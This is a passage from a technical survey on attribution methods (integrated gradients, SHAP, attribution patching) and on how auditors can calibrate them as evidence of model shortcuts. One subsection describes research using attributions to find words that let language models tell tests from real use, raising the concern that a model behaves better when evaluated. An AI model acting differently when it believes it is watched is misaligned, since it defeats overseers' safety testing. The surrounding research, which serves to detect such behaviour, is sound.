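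IG's remaining errors show what goes wrong on the path. One of the motifs contains a nitrogen with two short carbon chains. Its network has separate circuits for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and one with four, so it needs a unit that can count to four. When every input has risen to a share $\alpha$ of its full value, each neighbour sends a message of $\alpha^3$, because the message multiplies the values of the neighbour, the nitrogen and the bond. The counting unit then has the value

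$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

Its output stays at 0 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91 and then rises to 1. In one molecule, the fourth neighbour is a carbon outside the motif. The network detects the motif when this carbon is fully present or fully absent, but not when it is partly present, because then neither circuit works properly. Near the end of the path, increasing the carbon's presence slightly therefore raises the output. IG counts this brief effect, which peaks at about $\alpha = 0.98$, and gives the carbon a higher score than two of the motif's atoms. Errors like this affected 15% of the molecules with that motif.

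The error comes entirely from inputs that cannot occur, since no molecule contains 98% of a carbon atom. But the network does use the carbon to choose a circuit, so the positive score is less wrong about the internal mechanism than the benchmark makes it appear.

Matuszek and colleagues then built a second network for the simplest motif, adding redundant messages between neighbours. It gave the same outputs as the original on a million molecules, but its IG scores spread to atoms outside the motif. As with $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$, the two networks agree on actual inputs but differ on the fractional inputs along IG's path, so implementation invariance does not apply.

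Another network shows how much IG's results depend on the network's design. It uses a more conventional type of layer and detects molecules that contain both a fluorine atom and a carbon with a double bond to oxygen. The researchers again set the weights by hand and found no errors on a million molecules. IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. On average, a motif atom outranked a non-motif atom 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. Part of the reason is that the network represents oxygen by a row of zeros, which is also IG's baseline. IG therefore gives the oxygen no credit, although the rule requires that atom.

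False alarms are harder to interpret in these experiments. On 140,000 molecules without the motif, IG never gave any atom an unusually high score in the 14 main networks. This test is easy to pass because those networks output a constant 0 for such molecules, while an image classifier's output responds at least slightly to almost everything. In the more conventional network, IG singled out atoms in about 85% of molecules that didn't satisfy the rule. Many of these molecules contained one of the two required groups, which raises the network's internal total, so some of the alarms were justified.

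Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods, and say it cannot show how common these failures are in trained networks. Their networks have sharp rules and no irrelevant weights, unlike the networks an auditor is likely to meet. The benchmark networks are useful because someone can trace each error to its cause.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

The table shows the IG results from the 2026 experiments. Figures marked as estimates are calculated from the published means and standard errors for watermarked cats, with the alarm threshold at 1.8.

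| Experiment | Sense of reliance | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-built networks, Matuszek and colleagues | Dependence on a group of atoms | 99.8% of molecules ranked perfectly | 0 of 140,000 molecules |
| Conventional hand-built network, Matuszek and colleagues | Dependence on a group of atoms | 0 of 9,999 molecules ranked perfectly | Not given: 85% of molecules had outlying scores, some justified |
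| Watermarks, Clark and colleagues | Information about the class in training | Not given; estimate 64% | Not given; estimates 36% (balanced) and 97% (no watermarks) |
| Bird silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Dependence on one part | Not given; ranking barely above chance | Not given |
| Three-feature table, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Local sensitivity | Not given; overlap of 0.64 | Not given |
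| Retraining tests, Cai and colleagues | Information left in the pixels | Not given | Not given |

The rows are not directly comparable. A perfect ranking is a stricter requirement than an alarm on one suspected feature, since a single misplaced atom fails it. A perfect ranking is also less useful, because an auditor who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell where the relevant features end. An auditor of the X-ray classifier needs a comparison between networks that learned a shortcut and networks that did not. Only the watermark experiment makes that comparison, and its rates have to be estimated.

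## Attribution to the tokens and internal parts of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nobody can change the word "France" very slightly, so there is no gradient with respect to a word. But the model begins by looking up an embedding for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers, and it does have gradients with respect to those numbers. Attribution methods treat each number as a feature and add up the scores within a token. If a token has the embedding $e_t$ and the baseline puts $e'_t$ in its place, its IG score is

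$$\phi_t = (e_t - e'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} F\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is usually the logit, the raw output that the model turns into a probability, of one possible next token. So a long answer needs a separate attribution for each token.

### Baselines for text

Only the ends of the path that IG takes can be text. No token has an embedding halfway between "France" and a list of zeros, whereas a half-grey pixel is still a possible pixel. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes two variants that respond to this problem. Discretized IG replaces the straight line with a path meant to suit the gaps between word embeddings. Sequential IG scores one word at a time, starting from a mask token that stands for a hidden word and keeping the other words fixed. The word's total score is then the output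 with the word minus the output with the mask, which two runs of the model would give without any gradients.

The usual baselines ask different questions:

| Baseline | What it compares the token with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | No embedding at all | No token has this embedding |
| Mask token | An unknown word in the same place | Suits only models trained with masks |
| Padding token, which fills up short texts | An empty place | The model may not have learned to read it as one |
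| Mean embedding | A blend of the whole vocabulary | No text contains it |
| End-of-sequence token | The end of a text | It has a meaning of its own |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as its baseline, because masked words appeared often in its model's training. Models trained only to predict the next token have no such baseline, and they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token as a neutral signal. That token may not be neutral, since it can act as an attention sink, a token that draws much of a model's attention regardless of the text's content.

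An auditor can often avoid the problem by comparing two real prompts, such as one with "France" and one with "Italy". The score of "France" relative to "Italy" has a clear meaning, and both ends of the path are sentences the model could receive.

### Tests of IG on language models

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested IG on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of 1,000 English passages and of 1,000 English translations that followed the German original. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table combines the drops at the three levels, and a larger number is better. Input × gradient, a simpler method than IG, multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the actual input.

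| Model | Passages: random | IG | Input × gradient | Translations: random | IG | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
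| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

IG always beat random choice, so its scores carry some information about which tokens matter. But it needed 20 gradients where input × gradient needed one, and it was clearly better in only one of the twelve comparisons and clearly worse in six. The test should have favoured IG, because it deletes tokens by setting them to zero, which was also IG's baseline. Liu and colleagues think attention sinks partly explain IG's poor results, since they distort the gradients near the start of the path, where every embedding is close to zero.

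Some of these differences come from the test itself. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, the large gap for Gemma-3 1B on the passages disappeared (0.81 for IG and 0.80 for input × gradient), and so did IG's one clear win. The gap for LLaMA-3.2 3B remained, at 0.77 against 1.32. *ICE* (2026) likewise concludes that measured faithfulness depends on how the tester alters the text. It excluded IG for models with 7 billion or more parameters because IG needed too much memory.

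Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different flaw in a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. If a method gives every token a high score, the test keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original even if the method ranks the tokens poorly. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average score. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81 and 0.09 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average from 0.45 to 0.6.

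### Which words give away a test

Auditors of language models have to worry that a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses IG to find the words that reveal a test. The researchers asked two Phi-3 models to label texts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They attributed the difference between the two labels' logits to the tokens, using an all-zero baseline and 50 steps, and discarded the scores for tokens in their own instructions.

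This is a sensible way to find candidate words, but the scores explain only the label. A word that makes the model answer "Evaluation" may have no effect on how it handles a dangerous request in a real safety test. An auditor would check this by rewriting the high-scoring words in the safety test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

An auditor who has the weights can also ask which internal components an answer depends on. These may be single neurons, whole layers or attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task.

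Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In activation patching, researchers also run it on "The capital of Italy is" and store the activations. They then run the France prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the Italy prompt and let the rest of the network carry on from there. If $M$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of this intervention is

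$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

A large drop means that the answer depends counterfactually on what this component carried.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect as the change in activation times the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot(a' - a)$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) show in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. The calculation is the same as for input features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that feature attribution and component attribution use the same techniques and differ mainly in whether they credit input features or internal components.

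Researchers can dispute what an IG score of ½ on a marker should match, but an attribution patching score has a definite target. It estimates the effect on a given metric of replacing one activation with another in a given prompt. Anyone with the weights can carry out the replacement and calculate the error, $\Delta - \hat\Delta$. Someone without the compute to patch every component can patch a random sample to learn how far to trust the other estimates. Attribution patching scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function, so implementation invariance does not prevent them from being evidence about mechanism.

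### Why the estimate can be zero

Suppose $M$ depends on one unit through the saturating function used earlier, $M(a) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$. The unit's activation is 2 on the France prompt and 0 on the Italy prompt. Patching lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at $a = 2$ is 0, so the estimate is $0\cdot(0 - 2) = 0$. Averaging the gradient along the path from 2 to 0, as IG does, gives the true effect.

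A poor choice of metric can make every estimate zero. Some researchers measure the effect of patching by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output distribution is from the original one. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where all the gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using other metrics, such as the difference between two logits.

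Averaging gradients along the line between a component's own two activations always gives the right effect, apart from numerical error, because the method varies nothing else. But it requires many gradients for each component. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), integrated gradients (IG) takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

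A version that takes less compute, called EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that it adds up the gradients at several points between the two inputs, so every component can share the same few runs. However, all the components now change together. Let $M$ be AND or OR of two components that are both 1 on the France prompt and 0 on the Italy prompt. The one-step estimate for patching the first component alone is exact (−1 for AND and 0 for OR), because each function is linear in one component when the other stays fixed. If both components go from 1 to 0 together, the averaged gradient gives −½ for each function, the same even split that IG gave the marker and the shadow. Averaging therefore corrects the estimate for the saturating unit but makes the estimates for AND and OR wrong.

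### How well estimates match interventions

Syed and colleagues compared the two kinds of patching on a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. They patched edges, the connections along which one component passes its output to another. The estimates from attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but this does not quite follow. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of about 0.52. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the estimates and true effects are therefore spread almost equally widely, and the low slope would come from scatter rather than a general tendency to exaggerate. Syed and colleagues did confirm that some of the largest estimates were too high.

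Despite this, on two of three tasks the estimates recovered known circuits better than an established method based on activation patching. Inaccurate estimates of effect size can still show which edges matter. Syed and colleagues admit that the known circuits are also an imperfect standard, because people had found them by hand.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) made the same comparison for EAP-IG. EAP-IG's errors were generally slightly smaller than the one-step estimate's, but the improvement was tiny compared with the errors that remained. Its ranking of the edges tended to agree significantly less well with activation patching than the one-step estimate's ranking did. The AND and OR example may explain part of this, since blending whole prompts doesn't measure the effect of changing one edge.

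### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang traced the error to curvature, meaning changes in the gradient as the activation changes. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

For $M(a) = 4a(1 - a)$, with $a = 1$ and $a' = 0.5$, the one-step estimate is $(-4)(-0.5) = 2$. The correction is $\tfrac12\cdot(-8)\cdot 0.25 = -1$, which brings the estimate to 1, the true effect. On a real network, the correction takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass.

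Earlier remedies accounted only for the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the neuron alone led to errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

They propose first screening all components, which takes little compute, and then correcting the estimate only where the curvature term is large compared with it. That ratio is ½ in the example, so the estimate could be off by half its size. For large changes in activation, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. A single correction still fails when the function has a sharp corner. The saturating unit has no curvature at $a = 2$, so its corrected estimate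 is still 0, while five steps give −0.8. Their rule does flag the unit, because it treats every estimate of exactly zero as unreliable.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores directly instead of estimating individual effects. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, largely preserves the $k$ highest-scoring components and moves the others towards their values from the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Arora and colleagues report an average score of 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, where the runner-up scored 1.95.

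That lead is hard to interpret. A circuit that reproduced the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components, with the rest patched, raise the right answer's logit above the wrong one's by far more than the full model does. Arora and colleagues recognise that the metric has no upper limit, and they add a second metric for how often small circuits still give the right answer the higher logit. On that metric, their method does better than IG for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others.

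They also point out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their method, because the method learns an order instead of scores with a fixed total. It also optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. Avoiding the theorem removes one obstacle but does not make the order informative about tasks the method was not trained on.

### Attribution graphs and unrealistic activations

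Researchers often combine many such scores into an attribution graph. Its nodes are components or learned features that are active on a prompt, and each edge shows how strongly one node influences another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) drew such graphs for a small language model with 67 million parameters. They caution that the graphs don't show the functional relation between nodes, so a graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output.

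If a node $c$ has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that both equal 1, then $c = ab$ and $c = a + b - 1$ have the same value and the same gradients. Both give a graph with two edges of strength 1, so the graph doesn't show which function the node computes. An engineer who wanted to edit the model would need to know, because setting both inputs to 0 makes $c$ equal to 0 in the first case and −1 in the second.

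The strengths can be wrong too. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients underestimate the effect of removing a node whose influence passes through a saturated softmax, the function that attention heads use to divide their attention among tokens. If a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.99995. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces that weight to 0.5, but the one-step gradient estimate of the fall is only about 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider the graphs a useful basic picture of how information flows, which seems fair if someone then tests the important edges by intervention.

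Results from interventions are also open to doubt, because patching can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. In the example of the capitals, one attention head carries information about Italy while the others carry information about France. Each activation comes from a real prompt, but the combination may never occur in use, just as shuffling medical data can produce records of pregnant men. If the model reacts to the conflict, the measured effect includes that reaction. Setting an activation to zero may be even more artificial.

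Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing unusual combinations of seemingly unimportant parts can drastically change a model's output. They split their model's weights into small parts, identified those that seemed unimportant for a given text, and searched for the combination of these whose full or partial removal would disturb the output most. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. They suspect that such a search can exploit random noise in circuits the model is not really using, and they do not think an explanation has to survive every combination.

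Prompts that differ in a single word keep the mixture closer to ordinary activity, and repeating the intervention with several replacement words shows whether the effect depends on one of them. A small error between the estimate and the intervention doesn't rule out an artificial state, since both can describe the same artificial state accurately.

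## When an auditor can use an attribution as evidence

A high score on the marker is evidence that the classifier relies on the marker if such scores are more common among classifiers that do than among classifiers that don't. The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the marker in some stated sense, and let an alarm be a score above a threshold that the auditor chose beforehand. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds:

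$$\frac{P(R\mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{not }R\mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid R)}{P(\text{alarm}\mid \text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 classifiers rely on the marker, so the prior probability is 10%. A method with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 35% (a likelihood ratio of 2) flags 70 of these 100 classifiers and 315 of the other 900, so only about 18% of the classifiers it flags rely on the marker. A method with rates of 90% and 5% (a likelihood ratio of 18) flags 90 and 45, so about 67% of the classifiers it flags rely on the marker.

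| Detection and false-alarm rates (invented) | Prior | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 35% | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 70% and 35% | 50% | 67% | 32% |
| 90% and 5% | 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 90% and 5% | 50% | 95% | 10% |

The prior matters as much as the method, and the training data are a good source for it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in image sharpness. If such a network can separate a collection's positive films from its negative ones, any classifier trained on that collection could use the shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a public collection called COVIDx and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is a reason to start with a higher prior that a classifier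 trained on COVIDx relies on these shortcuts, though it may have learned something else.

The ratio also depends on what the classifier might be doing if $R$ is false. In the watermark experiment, the estimated rates give IG a ratio of about 1.8 when the alternative is a network trained with uninformative watermarks, but about 0.7 when it is one trained without watermarks. In the second case, an alarm is weak evidence against the shortcut.

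A rule that ignores the attribution scores raises an alarm with the same probability whether or not the model relies on the feature. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an alarm should not change the auditor's opinion. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods do no better than this in the worst case, so these two axioms cannot guarantee a ratio above 1. But the theorem concerns the least favourable models, whereas the ratio in Bayes' theorem compares alarm rates averaged over the models that developers might plausibly have produced. An auditor can estimate these rates by testing the method on similar models whose reliance on the feature is known.

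### Agreement between methods

Suppose IG and SHAP each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and both raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, given whether the classifier relies on the marker, the ratios multiply to 4 and a prior of 10% rises to 31%. If SHAP raises the alarm exactly when IG does, it adds no evidence and the probability rises only to 18%. The second method can also add little when the alarms overlap only partly. If both methods raise the alarm for 63% of the classifiers that rely on the marker and for 30% of those that don't, the joint ratio is 2.1 and the probability is 19%.

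Attribution methods that use the same baseline share some faults, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement can look impressive because attribution methods disagree so often. Sarpong and Commey report that in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But IG and SHAP with a fixed black baseline both assign zero attribution to a black pixel, whatever the network does with it, so if one misses a dark marker, the other will too. Erasing the marker is a better second test because it can mislead for different reasons, such as the strangeness of the edited film.

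In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply an idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that a result is more credible if several models with different false assumptions all lead to it. Schuster and Boge therefore want different attribution methods to agree, and they want each method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. The last requirement rules out methods that agree for a bad reason. For example, two methods that highlight bright objects in every film will agree on the marker even for a network with random weights.

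Schuster and Boge are too pessimistic for an audit when they say that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Experimenters can build or train networks whose reliance on a marker they know, and Schuster and Boge themselves call for such benchmarks to find out how closely consistency correlates with correctness.

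The same caution applies to repeated use of one method. If a hundred films have high marker scores, the auditor cannot apply the ratio a hundred times, because a bright marker on a black baseline may score high on every film even when the network has learned nothing about it. To make a claim about the classifier as a whole, the auditor needs rates measured across networks.

### Why a score near zero proves little

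The ratio for the absence of an alarm is one minus the detection rate, divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. If a method often misses reliance, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model does not rely on the feature. For the weaker invented method, the ratio is $0.30/0.65 \approx 0.46$, which reduces a prior of 50% only to 32%.

Practitioners nevertheless discard features whose SHAP values are close to zero across a whole dataset. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can be a mistake even if the values are exactly zero on all possible real data. Their example uses a function on a ring-shaped set of points, but a smaller example can be worked out by hand. Suppose hospital A uses marker types 1 and 2, hospital B uses types 3 and 4, and the four kinds of film are equally common.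 A classifier takes the marker type and the hospital as inputs and gives the following outputs, with parentheses around combinations that never occur.

| Marker type | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (3) |
| 2 | 1 | (0) |
| 3 | (3) | 0 |
| 4 | (0) | 1 |

Within each hospital, the marker type alone decides whether the output is 0 or 1. Yet interventional SHAP, which draws each unknown feature independently of the known ones, gives the marker type a value of 0 on every real film. Take a film from hospital A with marker type 1. The average output over real films is ½. Learning the marker type first changes the expected output to $(0 + 3)/2 = 1.5$, a rise of 1. If the hospital is already known, the expected output is $(0 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1$, and learning the marker type changes it to 0, a fall of 1. SHAP averages the rise and the fall and gets 0. They cancel because the calculation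 includes the classifier's outputs for the impossible films.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently, so that every combination can occur, and to compute and average the absolute SHAP values on the shuffled data. In the example, the marker type then gets an average of 0.625. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every such combination if and only if the function ignores the feature there. They also prove an approximate version. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

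$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] < d^2\epsilon$$

A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, the usual software approximation of SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error. The guarantee holds even when KernelSHAP's output is not close to the true values.

The guarantee is weak when there are many features. A constant output of ½ already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. The average SHAP value would have to be below 0.0025 for ten columns, and below about $10^{-10}$ for the 50,176 pixels of a small X-ray image. The average is also over shuffled records, and the error on real records can be larger if they make up a small part of the shuffled data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling to people who already use SHAP to select features, but say that better selection methods exist. Their theorems do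 not cover IG.

### Before computing any scores

An auditor should first state which kind of reliance is in question, because the same attribution score can be good evidence of one kind and useless as evidence of another. For the X-ray classifier, the auditor might ask how often erasing the marker from a film would change the diagnosis, which is a question about counterfactual dependence. An engineer who wants to know whether some group of units detects the marker needs different tests.

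The baseline should match the comparison the auditor wants to make. If the auditor wants to know the effect of erasing a film's marker, the baseline is the same film without the marker, and running the classifier on both versions gives the answer without attribution. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to erase can use a group of films as the baseline, such as those classified as healthy, and the attribution scores then suggest which regions account for the difference. The auditor should also decide whether to explain the raw output or the probability, since a feature can raise one and lower the other.

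The auditor must make these choices, and set the threshold for an alarm, before seeing the scores. Someone who tries ten baselines and reports the one with the most striking map has a much higher false-alarm rate than someone who uses a single baseline chosen in advance.

### Checking the computation

The next step is to rule out numerical error. For IG, this means checking completeness and increasing the number of steps until the marker's own total attribution converges.

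The scores should also stay roughly the same under choices that don't affect the question. If the contrast is "healthy films", any large random sample of healthy films is an acceptable set of baselines. Suppose the marker's share of the total is 0.1 with one sample and 0.5 with another. Whether an alarm set at 0.3 goes off would then depend on which sample the auditor drew.

### Calibrating on networks with known reliance

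To estimate the ratio, the auditor needs networks that resemble the audited one and whose reliance on the marker is known. The auditor could train 20 networks on films where the marker correlates with the diagnosis and 20 on films where it appears at random. The auditor would then erase and add markers to confirm that only the first group relies on them, and compute attributions for all 40 networks with the same settings.

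Forty networks give only a rough estimate of the ratio. If the method raises the alarm for 14 of the 20 networks that rely on the marker and for 7 of the 20 that don't, the estimated ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.03 to 3.9. That is barely enough for the auditor to conclude that the scores are better than guessing. If it raises the alarm for 18 and 1 instead, the ratio is 18, but the interval runs from about 2.6 to over 100, because the false alarm rate can't be estimated precisely from a single false alarm. Even with no false alarms among 20 networks, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

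The comparison networks should cover the realistic alternatives, including networks trained without a marker and networks that rely on weak shortcuts. A marker that predicts the diagnosis perfectly in training is easier to detect than one that is right 60% of the time, so a detection rate measured on the perfect marker would overstate the rate for weaker ones. If training new networks is too expensive, the auditor can fine-tune copies of the audited network, as long as the developer shares the weights.

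### Confirming the finding and reporting it

An alarm identifies a feature the model may rely on, which the auditor should then test by intervention. The test should use new films, because those chosen for their extreme marker scores are unusual, and an effect found on them may shrink or disappear on ordinary films.

For comparison, the auditor should also alter random patches the same size as the marker. The auditor should erase the marker in several ways, in case the model reacts to one odd-looking edit. The auditor must also add markers to films that lack them, because the AND and OR classifiers respond differently to adding and erasing. If erasing the marker changes none of 60 randomly chosen diagnoses, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 5% of diagnoses in the same population.

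Attributions help an auditor by reducing the number of regions to test. Erasing each of the 1,000 regions on each of 500 films would take 500,000 runs of the classifier, while testing only the ten highest-scoring regions on each film takes 5,000. This helps only if the regions that matter tend to be among those ten, which calibration measures.

The report should state the sense of reliance, the contrast, the settings, the calibration results and every intervention, including those that found nothing. Sarpong and Commey want studies to state five choices that determine what attributions mean: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the rule for passing credit through the network. No method uses all five, but readers need to know the relevant ones to interpret the scores.

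The report should also say which regions, hospitals and kinds of patient the auditor did not test. It should make claims that someone can check, such as "We found no reliance on the marker in films from hospitals A and B", rather than "the classifier does not use shortcuts", which goes far beyond the evidence. The report should make no claims about the disease because, as Oh and Jin argue, a faithful explanation describes only the model.

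### COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee carried out several of these steps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). This is the study of infection classifiers whose maps highlighted the left and right markers. The researchers had good reason to suspect shortcuts. In one of their two datasets, the 408 positive films came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative films all came from one American institution, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

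They used expected gradients with the negative training films as baselines, so the scores explained how the output for a film differed from the average output for negative films. This contrast makes sense for someone asking why the network called a film positive. To check stability, they repeated the calculation for several films with baselines from the other dataset and got similar maps. They also claim that path methods provably credit important pixels and never credit unimportant ones. The axioms guarantee less than this, because an important pixel that matches its baseline scores zero.

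Their strongest evidence comes from interventions. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative film, then did the same with 1,000 random patches of equal size. On the positive film, the new marker cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, and none of the random patches lowered them more. On the negative film, the new marker multiplied the odds by about a million, and only 4 random patches raised them more.

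The maps also highlighted the shoulders in positive films, where the shoulders tended to sit at the upper edge of the picture. This suggested a shortcut that is harder to guess in advance. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders of a negative film to the upper corners, the odds rose about 700-fold. Again, only 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

As a second line of evidence, they trained a generative network to make negative films look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, but it also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. On its own, this shows only that these features distinguish the two groups of films. The classifiers assigned most of the altered films to the opposite class, so the changes included features the classifiers used, but this doesn't show which ones.

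The study did not calibrate its maps against maps from similar networks that ignore markers, so nobody can say how often a map would highlight a marker that the network does not use. Training one network took about five hours on a single graphics card, so training 40 for calibration would have taken about 200 hours. The reported marker effects come from one pair of films, which is enough to show that markers can change the output enormously but not to estimate how many diagnoses depend on them.

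Testing at new hospitals would not have replaced this work, because some shortcuts are also effective there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can reliably recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a classifier could use either and keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital.

### Text classifiers

A model can fail to learn even a strong correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* on classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), so a classifier might answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word.

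First, a language model reads unlabeled examples and generates surface patterns as small computer programs that return true or false for a text. The researchers keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then check whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If it does, a second language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer. For example, "He never left the house" might become "He stayed in the house the whole time". If the predicted probability of the associated label falls by more than a set minimum, and the fall is statistically significant, the researchers conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

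This test confirmed nine of ten patterns in the data for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models trained on the same examples. One combination of words had an odds ratio of 10 with contradiction, but neither model depended on it. A prior based only on the strength of that correlation would have been badly wrong.

The procedure uses no attribution scores, so it illustrates the intervention step but not the value of attributions. An auditor could use IG to propose candidate words and then test them this way. Patterns written as programs can describe properties that no single word carries, such as sentence length or the overlap between two sentences, but they cannot describe shortcuts of topic or style that no exact rule captures.

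The results for film reviews show why the contrast matters. The researchers tested 13 patterns of sentiment words on two datasets and found that the classifiers depended on none of them. They expected this because reviews express their verdicts through words such as "excellent". But if the edits preserved the verdict, as the procedure requires, they presumably replaced one favourable expression with another. In that case, the finding means that the classifier doesn't need that particular word. Deleting the word might still change the output, so a high attribution score relative to a blank could also be correct.

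The edits also sometimes change the correct answer, as 6 of 100 accepted edits did in a check. A classifier that ignored the pattern and understood every sentence would rightly change its predictions on those six. If all six changes went in the same direction, the average probability could fall by up to 6 percentage points, twice the 3-point minimum for a confirmed effect. Effects near that minimum are therefore doubtful.

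When a text contained several confirmed patterns, the researchers removed them together. They acknowledge that the measured drop may exceed what any one pattern contributes. Joint removal also has an advantage, because removing patterns one at a time would miss cases like OR, where either of two patterns is enough. On a dataset of toxic comments, BERT depended on all ten patterns under joint removal and on nine under individual removal.

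### Explanations from an interested provider

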